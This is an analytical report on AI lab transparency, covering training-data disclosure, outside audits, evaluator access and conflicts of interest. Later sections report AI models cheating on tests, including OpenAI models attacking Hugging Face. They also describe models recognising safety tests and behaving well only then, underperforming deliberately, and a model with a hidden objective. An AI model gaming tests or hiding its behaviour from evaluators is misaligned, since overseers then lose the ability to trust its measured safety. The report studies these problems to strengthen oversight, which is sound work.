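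This also makes it hard to judge what Anthropic told the public. In its March 2024 document on the Claude 3 models, Anthropic listed public information from the internet and data from other companies as training data, and said that its web crawler did not get past passwords or login pages. If the denial is true, this description may have been accurate, but it gave readers no hint of the pirated library.

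Even discovery has limits, because somebody has to sue first and the documents may stay secret for a long time. Some filings in the Anthropic case remained sealed until January 2026, by which time the company had agreed to settle.

### OpenAI's answers about Sora

In March 2024, The Wall Street Journal asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, what data the company had used for Sora, its video-generation model. Murati said it was publicly available and licensed data. When asked whether that included YouTube videos, she replied, "I'm actually not sure about that," and would not give more detail. She later confirmed that the licensed data included material from Shutterstock, a stock-image company.

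Murati may really not have known, since a senior executive need not know every source of training data. But OpenAI could have looked up the answer. When OpenAI released Sora that December, it mentioned public datasets, web crawls and partnerships, including one with Shutterstock, in the system card, but did not say whether the crawls had covered YouTube.

Some indirect evidence suggests, but does not establish, that OpenAI trained Sora on videos from YouTube. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, a text model. In December TechCrunch found that Sora could produce video closely resembling well-known games. OpenAI therefore probably trained Sora on footage of games, but such footage is available in many places besides YouTube.

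### Training on users' conversations and code

Labs can also train models on what their own customers type. Contracts with businesses usually forbid this unless the business agrees, but the rules for individuals are looser. Arize compared the documentation for five coding agents as of July 15, 2026.

| Coding agent | Trains on an individual's code by default? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | No, the user chooses during setup |
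| OpenAI's Codex | Yes |
| Cursor | Yes, unless Privacy Mode is on |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, since April 24, 2026 |
| Grok Build | Has a setting, but its default is undisclosed |

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, now trains models on the prompts, answers and code snippets of people with individual Copilot plans unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub announced the change in March.

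Anthropic had made a similar change in August 2025. Until then it generally trained on consumers' conversations only with their permission. It then asked existing users to accept new terms that allowed training on chats and Claude Code sessions. The notice had a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch for training, which was on by default. New users of Claude Code do get a choice, as Arize says, but existing users who clicked "Accept" in a hurry that autumn agreed to training without really choosing it.

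A lab can truthfully say that users are free to opt out of training even if most of them have never noticed the setting. It could help outsiders judge this by publishing how many people have opened the setting and how many have switched training off.

People who find the setting still have limited control. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* gives the example of someone who runs Claude Code in a documents folder and forgets that one of the notes contains a medical record. As of January 2026, it found no way for individual users of Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini to view their sessions stored on the company's servers or delete just one. They could delete the whole account, or turn off training and wait for the data to expire, which took 30 days at Anthropic and OpenAI. On Gemini's free tier, Google anonymised the data, so it could not find and delete one person's sessions. *The Coding Agent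 Data Deal* nevertheless expects the labs to act in good faith and blames the poor controls mostly on how fast the products are changing.

Users can't easily check whether an opt-out works. The Grok Build captures, for example, could not show whether xAI had trained on the code. A user could put a random number in her conversations and test later models for it, but one person's chats would have very little effect on a model. If the number didn't turn up, she would not know whether the lab had respected her choice or had trained on her chats without the model memorizing the number.

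### Laws that require a summary

Two laws now require labs to describe their training data publicly. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" for general-purpose models. This has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level description of their datasets.

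Labs must disclose more on the EU's official form than they used to volunteer. They have to name the large public datasets they used and list the websites that supplied the most text, generally the top 10% by volume. They must also say whether they used customers' data. A lab that had trained on LibGen could no longer describe it only as "publicly available sources". It would have to account for LibGen somewhere on the form or break the law by leaving it out.

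California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose who owns or supplied their datasets, when they collected the data, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted works. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with short documents describing broad categories of data. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. A novelist learns little from being told that a dataset contains copyrighted works, since almost any large collection of web pages does.

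Outsiders can check parts of these summaries. A website's owner can search its visitor records for a lab's crawler and see whether the lab's EU summary lists the site. But a missing site doesn't prove that the summary is false, because the lab doesn't have to list smaller sources and may not have trained on what its crawler collected. The AI Act's preamble says that the EU's AI Office should check whether a lab has met its obligation to publish a summary, without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data for copyright.

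## What an auditor is allowed to see

An auditor can check more than readers of a training-data summary can, because the lab gives her access to records it doesn't publish. What she can find out depends on which records she sees, how long she has to study them and who chose the questions.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a lab promises to delete business customers' prompts after 30 days, and a hospital will sign a contract only if an auditor confirms this.

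1. The auditor and the lab choose a claim, in this case the 30-day promise.
2. They agree on a standard. They have to decide, for example, whether backups count and whether the lab may keep prompts that it has flagged for abuse.
3. The lab gives the auditor access to its storage systems and to the engineers who run them.
4. The auditor gathers evidence. She might take 300 prompts at random from the hospital's own records of a trial period, all more than 30 days old, and search the lab's systems for them.
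5. She reports a finding and how confident she is in it. If she finds none of the 300, she can say with 95% confidence that the lab still holds fewer than 1% of the hospital's old prompts in the systems she searched (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). She also lists the systems she could not search, since any of them might hold all 300.

An auditor might judge a safety claim against a law, common industry practice or the lab's own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use all three. Because a lab can rewrite its policy, the auditor also has to say which version she applied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a new threshold for automating AI research among the changes since the previous report.

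Brundage and colleagues also think auditors should be able to choose their own tests. If a lab picks the tests, it can pick ones it expects to pass. The lab should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but not to influence the conclusion.

An auditor can agree with a lab's conclusion and still reject the evidence for it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of evidence that had emerged since, including its own tests of the model. Someone who heard only that METR agreed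 with Anthropic would not learn that METR had found Anthropic's evidence insufficient.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage's institute, AVERI, published its proposal for auditing the leading labs in January 2026 with co-authors from more than two dozen other organisations. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough to create well-founded trust, because some details have to stay confidential and most readers would need an expert to interpret the rest. Other industries have had poor results from letting companies check their own work, which is one reason outside accountants examine corporate accounts. Some of the co-authors work for outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so their employers could benefit if labs commissioned more audits.

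The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence a reader can place in the findings.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the findings can cover | Possible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the lab supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, the best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less of the lab's word | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading labs |
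| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | The full range of systems, procedures and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose serious deception | Whether the lab has deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

Suppose a lab gives an auditor a table of test results. At the first level, she can notice that the results don't support the lab's conclusion, as METR did with the staff survey, but she probably wouldn't notice if someone had deleted the worst result before sending her the table. At the second level, she might compare the table with the lab's internal records. Only an audit at the fourth level could rule out that the lab had doctored those records too, and nobody yet knows how to do one.

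Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because a model that tests well can still be dangerous if the lab guards it badly or uses it carelessly in-house. They list four kinds of risk to examine: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

Most outside assessments fall short of even the first level, since they use only public information and products that anyone can buy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators who do get non-public access often receive little information and little time. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. The labs' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), is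 no more specific when it says that outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". A lab could therefore show an auditor very little and still comply with either text.

### Outputs, internals, staff and documents

An auditor with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers, much as a customer can. White-box access also lets her read the model's internals, meaning the numbers it computes in its hidden layers on the way to an answer. Labs are reluctant to grant white-box access because it could expose trade secrets.

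Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor gains from deeper access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model's internals each network could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which stood for computing power.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
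|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and more computing |
| Detect a developer who passes off the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals, especially the early layers |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | Four large language models | One layer of internals, with modest help from queries and computing |

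The first task is mostly counting. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 48% of otherwise similar applicants from another, a gap of 12 percentage points. If an auditor submits 100 test applications for each group, her estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so she could easily miss it. With 10,000 for each group, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and she can measure the gap without looking inside the model.

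Counting is less useful if the bank is cheating. If an auditor asks about one applicant, the bank might return the model's answer for someone else with a similar income, and that answer would look normal. The model's early layers are closest to the input, so they presumably still reflect which application it actually processed. An auditor who can read those layers might spot the mismatch.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and labs can sometimes trade one resource for another. A lab that refuses to open up its model could offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but this wouldn't work for an auditor who suspected manipulation. When the networks faced kinds of lies they had not trained on, access to extra layers sometimes didn't help, though extra computing still did.

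The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, and those in the fairness task took only five inputs from artificial data, so the results are only a rough guide to auditing a commercial chatbot. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment with a language model that had a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send the model questions did not.

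An auditor with complete access to a model still lacks much of the information she might want. She can't tell from the hidden layers whether the lab switched off its safeguards during a test, or how many disappointing results it left out of the system card. To find out, she needs documents and staff who will answer questions.

The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how a lab can limit this kind of access too. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI beforehand. The researchers could describe what had happened in more detail than any outsider had before, but they could not query the main model involved in the attack to see whether it would repeat the behaviour.

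METR's access to Anthropic has varied greatly between assessments. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. Most of its evidence therefore came from Anthropic.

The next month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had a narrower basis, relying entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic redacted nothing from their review but a great deal from METR's next report, which drew on far more confidential material. A report without redactions may just mean that the auditor saw little that the lab wanted to hide.

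### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The next report was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build better models, progress could accelerate further, and outsiders would have little warning because labs often use their most advanced models internally before anyone else can try them.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list of the data, which includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts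 for a model that did not yet exist.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR thought AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure of that figure.

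The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number, which Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. A result of 1.9 means that an index that used to rise by 10 points a year now rises by 19.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
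| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

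Access to unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic system card had put the speed-up at about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. He thinks the internal models rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue for that explanation.

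METR's finding was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Models could be improving twice as fast at tasks with a clear goal, such as making a program pass a set of tests, but more slowly at work that is hard to score, such as deciding which research question to pursue.

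### What the August risk report left out

METR also compared its evidence with what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In a private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

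METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. From figures in the private version of the Risk Report, METR worked out that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

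On this evidence, Anthropic's public sentence was not a lie, since it matched the company's best estimate. It was still misleading, because most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean the company was confident it was below two. They could not have learned otherwise from the published report.

A difference of a few hundredths matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. From the public version, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had just told investors that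 it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it said in an amended filing that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

### What a reader can conclude from a redacted report

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. METR could reveal that there were redactions and say which conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said some of the missing material was hard even to describe without giving it away. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further.

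A reader can be fairly confident that the acceleration is real, since METR had no obvious reason to invent it and Anthropic accepts it. Anthropic's agreement counts for less because rapid progress appeals to investors, and the company sold shares to the public two weeks after the report appeared. But the finding also made Anthropic's August statement look bad and put the company over a threshold in its own safety policy.

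The size of the acceleration is harder to judge. Some reasonable analyses of the published index give a figure as low as 1.1, which would be barely noticeable. A reader who believes the figure is close to two is partly relying on METR's reading of evidence that nobody else outside Anthropic can examine. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same documents might have settled on 1.5 without making a mistake.

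Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. Pip White, who runs its British and Irish business, refused on December 4. White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make "it hard for others to verify METR's work", which the company regards as a trade-off.

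Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a good reason to withhold the material from publication is not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. This seems right for Anthropic's stated reason, because a committee that keeps the report confidential does not speed up any rival. The committee would probably need its own experts to judge the technical evidence, but even without them it could see whether Anthropic had removed anything merely embarrassing.

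### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* was published in September 2026, after several leading companies had promised to let outside evaluators into their operations. It discusses how to make the results of such evaluations useful. An evaluator can spend weeks in a lab's offices and learn little about whether a claim is true. What she sees is evidence only if it would probably look different when the claim is false. METR thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February report failed this test because a few employees answering vague questions might have given similar answers whether the risk was high or low.

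The same problem affects tests of the models themselves. A model can cheat on a test and get a high score without having the ability being tested, as OpenAI's models were trying to do when they attacked Hugging Face. A model that recognises a safety test can behave well until the test ends. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness and warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless in testing and behave differently once customers are using it.

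Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 20% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never takes the shortcut in those. It will then take the shortcut in only 2% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would let an auditor estimate that 2% more precisely, but would bring her no closer to the true 20%. If a later model takes the shortcut just as often in real tasks but recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, and the lab can report a tenfold improvement in safety.

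In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more widespread than the company believes.

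Auditors can make tests more realistic, for example by using records of real work. They can also read a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a remark that it is probably being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that much of what researchers know about models deliberately underperforming comes from such reasoning, and warns that competition may push labs towards designs that don't produce it in readable form. Apollo Research argues that evaluators now need white-box access to look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. The lie-detection results of Goyal and colleagues partly support this, because access to internals did help, but a detector that works on familiar lies may fail on a new kind.

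### Whether labs act on the findings

*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if the underlying tests are rigorous and the results inform decisions. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for evidence that audit results do inform decisions.

Casper, Singh and two colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models. The researchers kept the 211 that were based on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of the labs' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

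They then searched for each company's response. To count, a response had to be public and in proportion to the risk. The company also had to name a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and say that it was acting on the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

Labs probably responded to more than 14% of serious findings, because a lab that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some labs may prefer to say nothing because describing a fix can reveal the weakness to attackers. Nobody outside the labs can say how much higher the true rate is.

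Governments did little more. The study found that 40 of the 211 findings had a documented influence on public policy, and only one had led to binding action. Casper and colleagues compared this with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend similar formal arrangements for AI evaluators, under which a company must respond to a serious finding and someone later checks that it has fixed the problem.

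## Whether auditors are independent of the labs

An auditor can have all the access she needs and still go easy on a lab because it pays her, might hire her or could refuse to let her back in. Many findings depend on close judgements, and even an honest auditor who hopes to be invited back may give the lab the benefit of the doubt each time without noticing.

### How a lab can influence its auditor

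An auditing firm that earns much of its income from one lab could lose that income by publishing a harsh report. METR has mostly avoided this problem. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading labs. But it accepts a large amount of free access to the labs' models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that this access is the main thing the labs sell and puts its value to METR in the millions of dollars. METR can't pay salaries with it, but relies on it for evaluations and research and would have to replace it if an offended lab withdrew it.

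Access probably gives the labs more leverage over METR than money does, since Anthropic admits METR's staff voluntarily and can stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab, with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank supervisor works for the government and can get bankers sent to prison, whereas METR has about 35 employees and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The comparison is poor because a bank can't remove its supervisor, but Gyges goes further and calls it "a malicious lie", without offering evidence that Amodei disbelieved it.

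Auditors' access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Some may hesitate after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, in a dispute that one of them linked to communication with METR.

Evaluators who expect to apply for a job at a lab also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Labs and evaluation organisations recruit from the same small group of specialists, and the labs generally pay more. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces people who have moved between AI companies, the charities that fund AI safety work and the organisations that evaluate the companies. The head of Guidelight, which works on AI standards, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor.

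A lab's investors may also fund its evaluators. Gyges describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the main source of money for non-profit work on AI, and says its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from, and METR later received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

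METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would generally have a conflict of interest.

None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and it has published some that were unfavorable to Anthropic, including its criticism of the August risk report. Former lab employees also know where to look for problems. But outsiders don't see the close judgments that an evaluator decided in the lab's favor, so they can't judge its independence from its published criticism alone. METR's own policy on conflicts of interest is to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman suspects that many people would,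 and asks how they would feel about an evaluator with similar ties to BP and Shell.

### The terms that labs offered in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in the autumn of 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The table combines terms from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

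| Evaluator | Work or access | The lab's control over reports | A tie that could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand | Free use of models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Attacks new models, assesses their alignment and tests safeguards | More limited rights to publish than METR has | Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture is a major customer |
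| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Each works within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Anthropic, a competitor, invested in Goodfire in 2025 |

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic itself decides which passages fall into the categories it can redact, so how narrow the redactions are depends on its own judgment. METR published a report three weeks after the announcement under broader terms, which it says let Anthropic redact "any non-public information". METR had started that work in August, so an earlier agreement may have applied.

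The Accenture arrangement is the hardest to defend. Accenture, a large consulting company, was already the biggest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture has enough other clients to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could still put a valuable business relationship at risk. When Anthropic announced the deal, it said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it was paying directly because neither source existed yet.

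### The dispute over what evaluators can publish

In September Amodei called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their most important findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that, by the same sources' account, both labs wanted strict control until at least October 5, and by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

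The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the people said the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who has seen how one lab trains its models could be very useful to its competitors. But an engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator about a botched safety test while a colleague from another department sits beside them. An evaluator that could work for only one lab would also depend more on that lab. METR has agreements with both companies, so they evidently did not bar whole organisations from working with more than one lab.

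Another of Reuters' sources, who knew about past dealings with the labs, said that the information a lab most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Anthropic, for example, considers details of its computing power and training commercially sensitive, but someone trying to establish how fast its models are improving would want those details. Even if both sides act in good faith, they will argue about how much the lab should disclose.

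Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not apply to all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

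Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, because a right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control. A new firm is also least able to resist such control, since it has no reputation yet and wants a second contract. If the two sources are right, the labs said in September what they thought evaluators should have but were not offering it at the time. The terms Anthropic announced for METR on October 15 came closer to Amodei's words, though the company still cut METR's November report heavily.

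### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on September 18, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. The letter has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. They say labs should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. They also ask for protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

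Accenture fails the condition about other business. METR's position is less clear. The letter allows redactions that protect "critical interests in intellectual property" if the process has a time limit, and Anthropic said it made cuts to METR's report to protect confidential information. The letter doesn't name anyone to decide whether a cut was justified.

The forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, were early adopters. After Bak-Coleman's first article, some people involved in the project cited AEF-1 in reply as evidence that they took independence seriously. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on December 3, Bak-Coleman (2026) responds with five criticisms of the standard.

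The checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so an evaluator who left the lab last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals commonly ask about recent years as well, and *PNAS* covers the past 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one person on METR's assessment of Anthropic had been talking to the company about a job. A May report evaluating OpenAI also credited a METR researcher who had recently worked there, and the report's checklist omitted the earlier job.

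Bak-Coleman is right about the question. But AEF-1 also has a general condition that the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and a pending job offer is one on any ordinary reading. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR did not hide them. The May report is the better example because it suggests that people filling in a checklist may leave out whatever the checklist doesn't cover.

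**Control by a competitor.** AEF-1 bars "the system provider", meaning the lab under evaluation, from controlling the evaluator. This would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator of Anthropic, although another clause requires disclosure of a competitor's shareholding. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for panels that write medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company that makes a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

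The closest real case is Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Nothing Bak-Coleman cites shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the stake. If Anthropic does either, Goodfire has a motive to be too harsh on OpenAI, and an overly harsh assessment would also mislead readers.

**Family, friends and colleagues.** In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. No specific question on the checklist would catch this. The general condition on conflicts of interest should catch it, but only if he decides that his sister's shares are relevant.

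Like every voluntary standard, AEF-1 can't remove an evaluator's worry that a lab won't invite her back if she writes a critical report. The forum asks labs in its letter not to retaliate, but a lab that retaliates can say it preferred another firm.

**Donors' investments.** Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator's donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. METR names many of its donors on its website, but the list doesn't show what shares they own. An evaluator could ask its largest donors about their holdings and publish the answers, though it may have little hope of tracing money that has passed through several charities.

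The forum had already conceded some of this in September, when it called its list of conditions incomplete and said that "far more work will be necessary". Several gaps would be easy to close. Adding "or in the past four years" to the question about employment would cover recent employees. A ban on everyone with a past tie to a lab would be a mistake, because it would exclude many of the people who understand how labs work.

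### A trial with pollution auditors

Bak-Coleman's cases show that conflicts of interest exist, but not how much they change what auditors report. The best evidence on that comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many polluting plants to have outside firms measure their emissions and report to the regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system, and the rest got a new one.

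1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not reward her for a clean report.
3. Other technical staff revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate when compared with these rechecks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust). In fact 59% did, and suspiciously many of the reported readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems were also more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the main problem was the arrangement rather than a few dishonest auditors. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by an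 average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most.

An AI lab that picks and pays its own evaluator has the same power over that evaluator as the Gujarat plants had over their auditors. But the Gujarat auditors were measuring something definite, so a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and check whether the first had invented its reading. Nobody can recheck in this way how much AI has sped up a lab's research, because two honest teams could disagree about the same evidence. Cotra points out that the risk of losing control of AI has no settled measure either. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has complained that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

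The Gujarat system would suit narrower claims better. A second auditor could search the same servers for prompts that a lab had promised to delete, or rerun a benchmark on the same version of a model with the same settings.

AI labs also have fewer possible auditors than the plants in Gujarat had. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many audit firms, so a plant could not know which firm would audit it. A lab that wanted its model tested for biological risks might find only two or three qualified evaluators, and they might share donors. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish a plant for a bad reading, which gave the plant a reason to clean up, while labs have not publicly responded to most serious findings about their models.

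The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A pooled fund without rechecks might achieve much less than an 80% reduction.

### What a passed audit is worth

Suppose a hospital is 80% confident that a lab deletes its data on time, and then learns that the lab has passed an audit. How much more confident it should be depends on how often a lab with a false claim would have passed too. If *t* is the chance that a true claim passes and *f* the chance that a false one does, the hospital's confidence after a pass is

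0.8*t* / (0.8*t* + 0.2*f*)

Suppose a hospital thinks a lab's claim is 80% likely to be true before an audit, and auditors pass 95% of true claims. If a lenient auditor also passes 40% of false claims, a pass raises that probability to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.08), or about 90%. If a stricter auditor passes only 5% of false claims, a pass raises it to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.01), or about 99%. The hospital's remaining doubt is nearly 10% with the first auditor and just over 1% with the second, although both wrote "pass".

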